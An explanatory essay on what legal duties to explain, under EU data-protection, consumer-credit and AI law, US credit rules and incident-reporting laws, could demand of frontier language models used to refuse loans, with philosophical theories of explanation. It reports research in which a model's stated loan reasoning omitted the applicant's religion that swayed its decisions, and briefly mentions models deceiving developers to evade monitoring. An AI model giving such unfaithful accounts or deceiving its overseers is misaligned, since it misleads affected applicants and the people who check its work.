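# What a Legal Duty to Explain Could Demand of Frontier AI Models

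## What is to be explained, to whom, and by what means

An explanation obligation is a legal duty to tell a person or an authority why an automated system produced a given result. EU data-protection law, the EU's AI Act and US credit law each contain one, worded differently. What the duty requires is fairly clear when the system is a points table or a list of eligibility rules, because somebody can look up which rule applied. It is much less clear for a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The hardest case is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The company that makes such a model is its provider, and an organisation, such as a bank, that uses it to make decisions is the deployer.

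So far, lenders have used language models mostly to support lending decisions. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) describes an agent at TD Bank that gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. According to *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (PYMNTS, 2026), banks now let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. European banks appeared more cautious a year earlier. *AI workshops with banks 2025* (ECB, 2025) summarises meetings between the European Central Bank and 13 banks. No bank reported using generative AI for credit scoring, and the banks cited development time, cost and trustworthiness as reasons. Older machine-learning systems sometimes decided small retail loans without a human. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) warns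 against generalising from so few banks, but a frontier model that refused loans on its own would have gone beyond current practice at all 13.

### From application file to decision

The deployer starts with an instruction, which can be very short. The lending prompt in *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, begins "You are an automated loan underwriting assistant" and requires a decision and an interest tier from 1 to 5. The applicant's file follows the instruction and lists income, debts, payment history, and perhaps includes a letter.

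Software then splits the whole text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. These lists pass through dozens of layers. Each layer mixes information between positions in the text, so that the numbers at "missed" can affect those at "payment" and at the final word of the file, and then transforms the list at each position. The numbers computed in the layers are called activations, and they differ from file to file. Other numbers, called weights, control the mixing and transforming. They are set during training and stay the same for every applicant.

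After the last layer, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities by dividing each one by a setting called the temperature, taking the exponential, and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose "refused" has a score of 2, "approved" has a score of 1, and every other token scores too low to matter. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 73% and 27%; at temperature 0.5 they are 88% and 12%. The software samples every token, including "refused", by drawing at random according to these probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

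A model can therefore refuse a file on one run and approve the same file on the next. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, can remove this variation. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, repeated 1,264 unchanged questions to small open models under greedy decoding and got the original choice every time. Deployers of frontier models may not have that option. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, ran five such models through their vendors' interfaces and could not set the temperature.

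So the explainer must first settle what the "result" is. It might be the refusal itself or the probability of refusal. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), for example, presents a model's choice between two applicants for a nursing job as 26% against 74%. A refusal that had a 51% chance seems to need a different explanation from one that was nearly certain. The probability is also not always a reliable guide to the decision. In one of Rastogi's examples, when the text supplied a fact that a model's output had described as missing, the model switched to an option it had previously rejected. Yet when the model had to answer with a single letter, the probability of that option rose only from 0.055 to 0.079.

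Many deployers also have the model write out reasoning before it answers. The model generates this text, called the chain-of-thought, by the same token-by-token procedure. The text then becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so it can influence the decision. But the file also remains in the input, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that the chain-of-thought will mention every part of the file that influenced the answer.

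An expert who skipped the text and read the weights alone could not explain why one applicant was refused, because the weights are identical for all applicants. Adding the activations gives a complete record of the arithmetic. Someone who had both could replay every step and arrive at "refused" again, but would still not have a reason that mentions income or payments. In general, no single number stands for "missed payment"; a concept is spread over many numbers, each of which takes part in many concepts. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) borrows a distinction from the philosopher Florian Boge. Some opacity comes from the way developers prepared the data and ran the training, and better records would reduce it. The opacity of what the weights and activations represent is, on this view, irreducible. "Irreducible" may be too strong, since a whole research field works on reducing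 this opacity, but nobody can simply look up what the numbers represent.

Most deployers do not have the model's weights. Machado (2026), a member of the ECB's supervisory board, notes in the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not* that banks often get generative AI from a few outside providers, whose products are built on models "not fully transparent to users".

### A refused loan, in two versions

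In a hypothetical case, a lender uses a frontier model to assess loan applications. The model refuses a loan to an applicant who has an income of 2,100 euros a month and one missed payment. It always gives the same answer to the same file, so random sampling doesn't affect the decision. In version A of the case, either fact alone is enough for refusal, while in version B refusal requires both.

| Income | Payment record | Version A | Version B |
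|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 euros | one missed payment | refused | refused |
| higher | one missed payment | refused | approved |
| 2,100 euros | no missed payment | refused | approved |
| higher | no missed payment | approved | approved |

The applicant's file and the decision are the same in both versions, and the lender's letter could be too. The versions differ only in the lower rows, which show what the model would have done with files this applicant never sent. In version A the refusal is overdetermined, meaning that two causes were each enough to produce it. Suppose the letter gives the missed payment as the reason, and the applicant reapplies once it drops off the record. The model then approves the loan in version B but refuses again in version A, even though the missed payment was enough for the first refusal.

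Arunkumar gives a close parallel from US public housing. A family has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in, and either fact alone bars admission. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, explained the refusal by the assets alone and cited the right regulation. A family that acted on this explanation would reduce its assets, reapply, and be refused again because of the home. The parallel is imperfect because a fixed set of encoded rules made the decision and the language model only explained it. The fixed rules also let Arunkumar identify the reasons exactly. They allow 2,304 combinations of facts, so a computer can check every one and list which facts were sufficient for each refusal. A loan file in free text has no such list of combinations. Of the 2,292 housing combinations that lead to refusal, 2,204 have two or more separate reasons, though these are counts of possible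 cases and do not measure how often real families fall into them.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the model's output. Its plausibility is how convincing a reader finds it, whether or not it is faithful.

A model's stated reasons can leave out what changed its decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which models judged pairs of loan applications that differed in one attribute. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, rejected one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning for the rejection treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while its reasoning for the approval treated the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Neither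 text gave religion as a reason, and either one, read alone, would satisfy most loan officers.

One flipped pair is weak evidence, because random sampling could have changed the decision anyway. The stronger evidence comes from the full set of 2,500 applications, where the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a gap that would arise by chance less than once in a million times. When the decision flipped, the model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. The cause remains somewhat uncertain because a language model wrote the paired versions and may occasionally have changed more than the religion.

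The debt ratio may well have mattered too, in which case the reasoning was partial rather than false. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* calls an explanation incomplete if it omits factors that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites factors that did not. A letter to the refused applicant that mentions only the missed payment is incomplete in both versions of the case. A letter that cited the applicant's postcode would be unsound if the postcode had no influence.

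An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. In the same loan experiment, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, approved applications in proficient English 4.8 percentage points more often, again mostly without citing the language as a reason. A refusal letter that cited the applicant's English could be faithful, but few readers would find that a convincing reason to refuse a loan.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers also use "faithfulness" to mean whether a text is supported by the input it came from. By that measure, a letter that mentions the missed payment is faithful if the file contains one, whether or not the model used it. A lender could check every letter this way without learning anything about why the model refused the application.

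Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible but mostly cannot judge whether it is faithful, which is a problem for a legal duty to explain. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer was wrong. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), on credit scoring, claims that a fluent rationale with no basis in the model persuades more than the correct one. Experts have better tools than the applicant but cannot observe faithfulness directly either. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains, they assess it through proxies, each with its own assumptions, and the results can vary between tasks and models. A claim that a method is faithful is therefore only as reliable as the test used to support it.

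### Recipients and objects

Three parties may be owed an explanation: the affected person, the deployer and the authority. Finer divisions exist (Herrera reports one with six audiences, from developers to society at large), but only these three matter for a legal duty.

The applicant wants to know why the loan was refused and, usually, what would change that decision. A readable letter is less useful to a supervisor, who, according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, wants to know whether the stated reason is the operative one, meaning whether the explanation is faithful. The two also need different amounts of detail. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), cites guidance for insurance supervisors under which auditors and supervisors should get fuller technical information than policyholders.

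The deployer normally owes the explanation, but it also needs one itself. A lender that rents a model from a provider cannot pass on an explanation it does not have. Machado lists who inside a bank must be able to follow a model: decision-makers need to understand what drives its outputs, risk managers to challenge them, internal auditors to review them independently, and senior managers to take responsibility for their use. On this view, a bank does not really control a model unless it can explain the model's behaviour in terms that help with decisions. In practice, some banks in the ECB workshops understood human involvement in credit decisions as little more than having someone explain the decision to a customer who asks.

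An explanation can also cover either a single decision or the system in general, and official definitions implicitly differ on which. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote US regulators, for whom explainability concerns "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", a description of a system. They also cite the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which the people affected should be able to understand how an outcome came about.

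Explaining a system and explaining one of its decisions reveal different things. "Income and payment history are the main factors" may be true of the lender's system in both version A and version B, in which case it doesn't tell the applicant which version applies. No single letter could have revealed the 3.7-point gap between religions, which shows up only across many files. But explaining one decision still requires some knowledge of the system, because to learn whether the applicant's refusal belongs to version A or version B, somebody has to find out how the system treats files that differ from the applicant's.

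### Five methods

Five methods can produce an explanation of a language model's decision. The first is to make an intervention on the input, such as deleting only the missed payment from the file, and rerun the model to see whether the decision changes. The second, feature attribution, gives each part of the input a number for its share in the output, so income might receive 0.6 and the missed payment 0.3. The third is chain-of-thought, the reasoning text that the model wrote before its answer, which the lender can hand over as the explanation. The fourth is a self-explanation, in which the model is asked after its answer why it gave it. The fifth is circuit analysis, in which researchers search the model's weights and activations, which usually only the provider can access, for a circuit. A circuit is a set of connected internal components that researchers believe carries out one computation,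 such as comparing an income with a threshold.

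## What existing law requires an explanation to contain

Whether any of these five methods would satisfy a legal duty to explain depends on what the law requires an explanation to contain. Courts have worked this out in most detail for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Newer EU laws on consumer credit and AI give similar rights in somewhat different words. US credit law is older and requires a simpler explanation.

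### The GDPR and the dispute over its meaning

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may still make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

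Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to receive, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision and about the decision's significance and likely consequences. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. For the refused loan, the controller is normally the deployer.

Neither article uses the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, which lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but do not create rights on their own, and legal scholars disagreed for years about whether people had a right to have specific decisions explained. Sceptics pointed out that an earlier draft had contained such a right and that the legislators had apparently left it out on purpose. They read Article 15 as entitling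 people only to learn how a system works in general. Their opponents replied that Article 22 lets people contest a decision, which nobody can do effectively without knowing the reasons for it. A lender that wrote "income and payment history are our main factors" to every refused applicant would comply on the sceptics' reading but not on their opponents'.

The word "solely" caused a separate problem because lenders often buy a score from another company and leave the final decision to an employee, who may do little more than follow it. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered a German credit agency whose negative assessment had led a lender to refuse a loan. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, the agency described its method in general terms, kept the weighting secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score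 was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the duty to disclose would fall only on the lender, which would not have the agency's information.

The same reasoning would probably cover a loan officer who nearly always follows a frontier model's recommendations. It is less clear whether that reasoning would make the model's provider responsible for the explanation. A credit agency collects data on people and sells scores, whereas a provider may only run the model on files the lender sends.

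### Dun & Bradstreet

The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled the main dispute. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to a woman known in the proceedings as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, citing trade secrecy, and lost in 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and the court found that this did not let her understand how her score came about.

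CK then had a final judgment, but the company gave her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had already done enough. She challenged the city's decision in a Vienna court, which had to work out exactly what the company owed her and appointed an expert. The expert concluded that the company should disclose at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the other information. The court had a particular reason to want a check, because the information CK had already received showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had led to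 her being turned down.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for them. It reasoned, much as the sceptics' opponents had, that people must understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. If the company's "equal weighting" account did not match the assessment that led to the refusal, the company had to explain how that assessment reached its result. Explanation research calls this requirement faithfulness, though the Court did not use the word.

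It also asked for the explanation to be intelligible. A complex mathematical formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise enough for the recipient to understand. For a language model, this means that handing over the weights and activations would not be enough. However complicated the operations are, the controller must ensure that the person can understand which of their personal data the system used. This requirement is harder to apply to a language model than to a points table. A table uses the data it has rows for, but a language model takes in the whole file, so the data it "used" could mean everything in the file or only the parts that influenced the result.

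The Court gave an example of what might suffice. For a credit profile like CK's, the Vienna court could find it transparent and intelligible enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For the refused loan, this would be more informative than a list of factors. In version B, the lender could write that the model would have approved the loan without the missed payment. In version A, it would have to write that a higher income or a clean payment record alone would not have helped, but both together would have. However, the Court said only that a national court "could" accept such an explanation, and only for this kind of profiling.

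The judgment is less helpful on how anyone could check that an explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to determine that the decision was actually based on the information she received. It feared that companies could otherwise provide incorrect information. The Court of Justice replied that a different part of Article 15 lets people check their personal data. But CK could confirm that all her data were correct and still not know whether the company had truthfully described how it used them.

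The Court's Advocate General, who gives a non-binding opinion before the judges rule, went further than they did. He thought the explanation should let the person objectively verify the "causal link" between the method and criteria and the result (AlgoSoc, 2024). The judges adopted several of his other points but did not repeat this one. Under current law, the explanation must be true, but the person receiving it has no clear right to the means of checking it.

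### When the explanation would reveal a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had cited trade secrecy as a reason not to explain further. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company cannot make that decision itself. A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. It may order full or partial disclosure, but should not leave the person with nothing. It must also decide case by case, so the Court ruled out an Austrian provision that denied access, as a general rule, whenever access would compromise a business secret.

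This procedure might also help with checking, because the authority could compare the full information with what the company told the applicant, and the authority's staff have a duty of secrecy. The Vienna court had suggested such a comparison, though the judgment mentions only balancing interests. But the procedure suits a scoring formula better than a frontier model, because the lender usually does not have the model's weights. The GDPR lets authorities demand information from a processor (a company that handles personal data on a controller's behalf), and a model provider may well be one. However, the authority could not tell from the weights why the model refused the loan.

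### Consumer credit and the AI Act

Since 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive has also let EU consumers request a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of their creditworthiness assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. They can also state their point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. The assessment only has to "involve" automated processing of personal data, which is a lower threshold than in Article 22 of the GDPR, so a lender cannot avoid the duty by having an employee make the final decision. The directive applies through national implementing laws and does not cover mortgages or, in general, loans above 100,000 euros. The right is too new for courts to have said how the explanation it requires differs from the one in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

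*Article 86* of the AI Act, as given by the AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain from the deployer clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the "main elements" of the decision. It is unclear how much these explanations must say about how the model produced its output. For example, a bank might write that a model recommended refusing a loan, that an officer agreed, and that low income was the main element. This describes the system's role, but it explains the model's recommendation accurately only if the model also relied mainly on income.

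The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July and delayed rules for high-risk systems, including those used for credit assessment (National Law Review, 2026). The wording of Article 86 appears unchanged, but the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (*The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, Future of Privacy Forum, 2026).

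Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter. In an *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (European Commission, 2025) for member states, the Commission explained that the article may already apply but has no practical effect, because no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The Commission was discussing its proposal rather than the final law, but the reasoning should still hold because the final law postpones the same rules.

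Article 86 also gives way wherever other EU law already provides the same right. Which law matters for a refused loan therefore depends largely on what the human did:

| How the lender decides | GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive | AI Act, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses without a human | applies | applies to loans in its scope | probably adds little |
| An officer nearly always follows the model | probably applies, after *SCHUFA* | applies to loans in its scope | probably adds little |
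| An officer weighs the model's output against other evidence | probably does not apply | applies to loans in its scope | fills gaps, such as mortgages |

The bottom left entry is "probably" because Article 15 requires information about the logic "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22, which leaves some room to argue that the requirement extends to other decisions.

### The Dutch draft guidance

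None of these laws specifies how to explain a decision by a language model. The Dutch data-protection authority has come closest, in draft guidance on the GDPR that it published on 21 April 2026, with comments due by 26 May. The draft is not binding, and even the final version would only be the authority's interpretation, which a court could reject. The authority announced in the notice for a workshop at the data-protection conference CPDP, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, that it would publish the final guidance later in the year, but it does not appear to have done so by early December.

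The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidelines distinguish a general explanation, which companies should offer everyone in advance, from a specific one given on request. According to *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (Hogan Lovells, 2026), the specific explanation covers the personal data used as factors, the weight of each factor in that decision, intermediate steps such as scores, and the relationship between the data and the outcome. This looks more demanding than the example in *Dun & Bradstreet*, where it might have been enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. The authority suggests layering the explanation, starting with a short overview, so that the extra detail doesn't make it unintelligible.

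How much a company can explain depends on its model, and the draft places models on a scale from "insightful" to "opaque". *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (PPC Land, 2026) gives the fullest account of this scale. Insightful models include small sets of rules, small decision trees and simple formulas. The authority's example prices a house in Groningen at 100,000 euros plus 5,000 for each square metre, so anyone can see that an 80-square-metre house costs 500,000 euros and that each extra square metre adds the same amount. Larger versions of these models and some neural networks fall in the middle, and additional techniques can make them at least partly transparent. Opaque models have many inputs whose effects are neither proportional nor consistent in direction, and the authority sees no technique that explains them well enough.

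A frontier model counts as opaque. *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) gives large neural networks as its example of opaque models, and concludes that organisations using such models for automated decisions are unlikely to meet their GDPR obligations. The authority wants companies to determine, before deploying a model, whether they can explain its decisions. If the final guidance keeps this position, a Dutch lender could hardly let a frontier model refuse loans on its own.

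For models in the middle of the scale, the draft discusses feature attribution methods, such as the widely used SHAP and LIME, and comparisons with fictitious applicants who would have received a different result. PPC Land describes a Finnish case that shows what such a comparison can reveal. A man whose loan application had been rejected automatically asked for an explanation and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. Still, the authority cites an interdisciplinary study that found no available technique complete enough for the person to check the decision, and warns that companies may have to add information.

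A lender could object that the authority is stricter than the Court. Anyone who can run a model, even an opaque one, can change a file and see whether the decision changes, and the Court has said that this kind of information might be enough. The authority could answer that the Court was considering a credit profile built from a limited set of data. A free-text file can vary in far more ways, so a few comparisons may miss what mattered. The Court's cautious wording is consistent with both positions.

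According to the draft, asking a language model to explain itself does not produce a valid explanation under the GDPR. Its example is a model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 and, when asked why, answers that 3 multiplied by itself is 9. That is a good reason to believe the answer, but it doesn't show how the model produced it. The authority adds that a model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training, and cites a 2024 paper for the claim that language models cannot explain themselves.

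The example only partly supports the rule. It shows that a self-explanation can be correct without giving any information about the model. But if a model's explanation is that it refused a loan because of a missed payment, that is a testable claim about its own decision. The authority's stronger point is that a company should test such a claim before sending it out.

The draft also draws on an Amsterdam court's ruling that words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" are too unclear for an explanation. The authority would have a lender state plainly that the requested amount had the greatest effect on the refusal. That is reasonable when a formula made the decision, but when a language model did, the lender may have only uncertain evidence about which factor had the greatest effect, in which case a plain statement would claim more than the lender knows.

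The rules may also change. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals include amendments to the GDPR's provisions on automated decisions, and the Dutch government has warned that some of the amendments would weaken core data-protection principles.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the same Dutch authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over automated decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026), a notice by the French data-protection authority, traces the case to a collective complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's systems had blocked accounts temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human was involved in these decisions. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked.

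Uber disputes part of this. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*, a report carried by Euronext. Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October the European Data Protection Board's notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, recorded no final court decision. The fine rests on Article 22 and on Article 13, which requires companies to inform people about automated decisions when collecting their data. The appeal could therefore clarify when a decision counts as fully automated, but is less likely to establish what a good explanation of a single decision contains.

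### Credit refusals in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether or not they used a computer to decide. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The regulation expressly rejects statements that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

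Under the official interpretations published with the regulation, the stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. This is close to the European requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied", but the US notice can be much less detailed. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable even though "too short a period of residence" would be clearer. According to the interpretations, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

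In both version A and version B of the refused loan, a notice that listed "income" and "payment record" would be accurate and would probably comply. But the applicant could not learn from it whether a clean payment record alone would lead to approval. A notice that listed only the missed payment would probably violate the rule in both versions, because income was also a principal reason.

The interpretations suggest ways to pick the principal reasons from a points-based system. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. If an applicant gets 20 points for payment record against an average of 45, and 40 for income against an average of 50, the shortfalls are 25 and 10, so payment record is the leading reason. Lenders may use any other method that gives substantially similar results. But a language model does not award points,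 so there is no obvious benchmark for judging whether results are similar.

In a 2022 circular, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The circular is the agency's interpretation of the rule and creates no new duty, but its position follows fairly directly from the requirement that reasons be accurate. Its conclusion that a lender should not use a model to refuse people if it cannot explain the refusals resembles that of the Dutch draft.

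Colorado tried to extend such duties well beyond credit with its 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act, which covered decisions about jobs, housing, insurance and several other matters when an AI system was a substantial factor. As passed, the act required the deployer to tell an adversely affected person the principal reasons for the decision, how and to what degree the system contributed, and the type and source of the data. The person could also correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The act let the state's attorney general make detailed rules. But the legislature postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and lawmakers continued to discuss replacing it, so the 2024 wording may not be current law.

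### What providers must tell authorities after an incident

Most of the explanations discussed so far are ones that deployers owe to the people affected. Providers of frontier models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to public authorities. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. They must document serious incidents and report relevant information about them, along with possible corrective measures, without undue delay. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission published a reporting template in November 2025.

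The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, specifies what such a report contains. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the act. A report under the Code covers the harm, the chain of events that led to it and the model's involvement. It also includes a root cause analysis, which describes the outputs that contributed to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. This is a full obligation to explain, because the provider has to report why the model produced those outputs. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm, and the final one within 60 days of the incident's resolution, so a provider can begin with what it knows and investigate the cause afterwards.

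California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The report does not have to include a cause, and the law exempts it from public-records requests.

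Even so, a developer sometimes needs a partial explanation to know whether it must report. A critical safety incident can occur when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. If a model gives its developer a false account of what it has done, the developer has to judge whether the model was deceiving it or had made a mistake in order to decide whether the law applies. The text of the false account may not be enough to tell.

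## Contrastive and causal theories of explanation

The laws that require explanations use phrases such as "principal reasons", "main elements" and "the procedure and principles actually applied", but they don't define what makes a fact the reason for a decision. Two kinds of philosophical theory help here. In contrastive theories, an explanation answers why one thing happened and not another, and in causal theories, it identifies what caused the outcome. The two are compatible, since most contrastive explanations cite causes. Logicians and computer scientists have stated both precisely enough to apply to the refused loan.

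### Fact and foil

The same why-question can ask for different explanations. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen considers the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The questioner may want to know why Adam chose the apple over other fruit, or why he ate it rather than giving it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" explains why he didn't give it back, but not why he chose the apple over other fruit. Philosophers call what happened the fact, and the alternative the foil.

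For van Fraassen, which question someone is asking depends on the fact, the set of foils, and a "relevance relation", which is the kind of reason the questioner wants. In his example, a father asks his son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This would be a good answer if the two were rewiring the house, but the father probably wanted to hear that they were expecting company. A lender that told an applicant "the token 'refused' had the highest score" would likewise be giving the wrong kind of reason.

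A why-question also has presuppositions. "Why did the model refuse my application rather than approve it?" assumes that the model refused it. If the model recommended approval and a loan officer overruled it, the lender should correct that assumption before giving any reasons.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen sets no limits on the relevance relation. If a questioner counted astrological influence as relevant, the positions of the planets could explain the date of someone's death. This is a serious problem for a general theory of explanation but a smaller one for a legal duty, because the law can set the limits. The requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" rules out reasons that had no influence on the decision.

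Van Fraassen's account of good answers also suits models that sample their outputs. He asks how far an answer favours the fact over its foils, rather than how probable it makes the fact. In his example, ten outcomes each start with a probability of about 0.099. An answer lowers the probability of the outcome that occurred to 0.090 and that of each of the others to about 0.001. The answer is informative even though it makes the fact slightly less likely. He says he is less confident about this part of his theory, and he proposes no exact measure.

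### How a new foil changes the answer

Suppose the lender's instruction also tells the model to send a file to a loan officer whenever the applicant's documents contradict each other. The refused applicant's documents are consistent. The applicant can now ask two questions about the same refusal:

- Why refused and not approved? Because of the income and the missed payment, in a way that depends on whether this is version A or version B.
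- Why refused and not sent to a human? Because the documents were consistent.

Neither answer works for the other question, because a better payment record would not have sent the file to a human and contradictory documents would not have got the loan approved.

In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton rejects the exclusion model, on which explaining why a file was refused also explains why it was refused rather than approved or sent on, since refusal rules out both. He objects that this makes the foil, the alternative that did not occur, irrelevant. Under his own difference condition, explaining why the fact occurred and not the foil requires citing a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. If Smith developed paresis, a form of paralysis caused by syphilis, and Jones did not, Smith's syphilis explains the contrast only if Jones didn't have syphilis too.

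The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a weaker requirement, that the cited cause would not have caused the foil if the foil had occurred. Version B of the loan case, where refusal requires both facts, illustrates Lipton's objection. In this example, a second applicant also missed a payment but earns more, and the model approved that applicant's loan. The first applicant's missed payment meets Lewis's requirement because it helped cause the first refusal and could not have caused anyone else's. But it doesn't explain why the model treated the two applicants differently, whereas Lipton's condition correctly selects income.

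Lipton points out that a comparison with another person is usually a substitute for the ideal one, which in Smith's case would be with Smith himself without the disease. Nobody can observe that. With a language model, the lender can get much closer to the ideal comparison by changing the applicant's own file and running the model again. Lipton leaves some problems open, including what to cite when fact and foil differ in several causes. In version A, this problem arises in every comparison with an approved applicant, because they all differ from the refused one in both income and payment record.

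The lender can also mislead through its choice of foil. In version B, it can focus the explanation on payment records by comparing the applicant with someone who has the same income and a clean record, or on income by choosing someone who also missed a payment but earns more. Both explanations would be true. The problem is worse when the two applicants share a factor that affected the decision, because a comparison can only reveal differences. If the model penalised applicants for their mother tongue, the lender could hide this by always choosing an approved applicant with the same mother tongue.

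This is a good reason not to let the lender choose the foil, but it doesn't count against contrastive explanation in general. A lender that answers a question about a different foil has not answered the applicant's question, even if everything it writes is true. The obvious default foil is the outcome the applicant asked for, which is approval of the same request by the same person. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) discusses a formal distinction between "counterfactual" contrasts, which compare what happened with something that did not happen, and "bi-factual" contrasts, which compare two things that both happened, such as the decisions on two applicants. Bi-factual contrasts are useful for detecting discrimination, as long as the applicant or an authority can choose the comparison.

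### How people select explanations

Even with a fixed foil, an event usually has more causes than people want to hear about. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, reviewed how people choose among them in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), drawing on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He found that people ask for contrastive explanations, often without stating the foil, and that they select one or two causes and rarely expect a complete list. They also find causes more satisfying than statistics, so "most applicants like you default" is a weaker explanation than a fact about the applicant. Explanation is also social, in that a good explainer adapts the answer to what the listener already knows.

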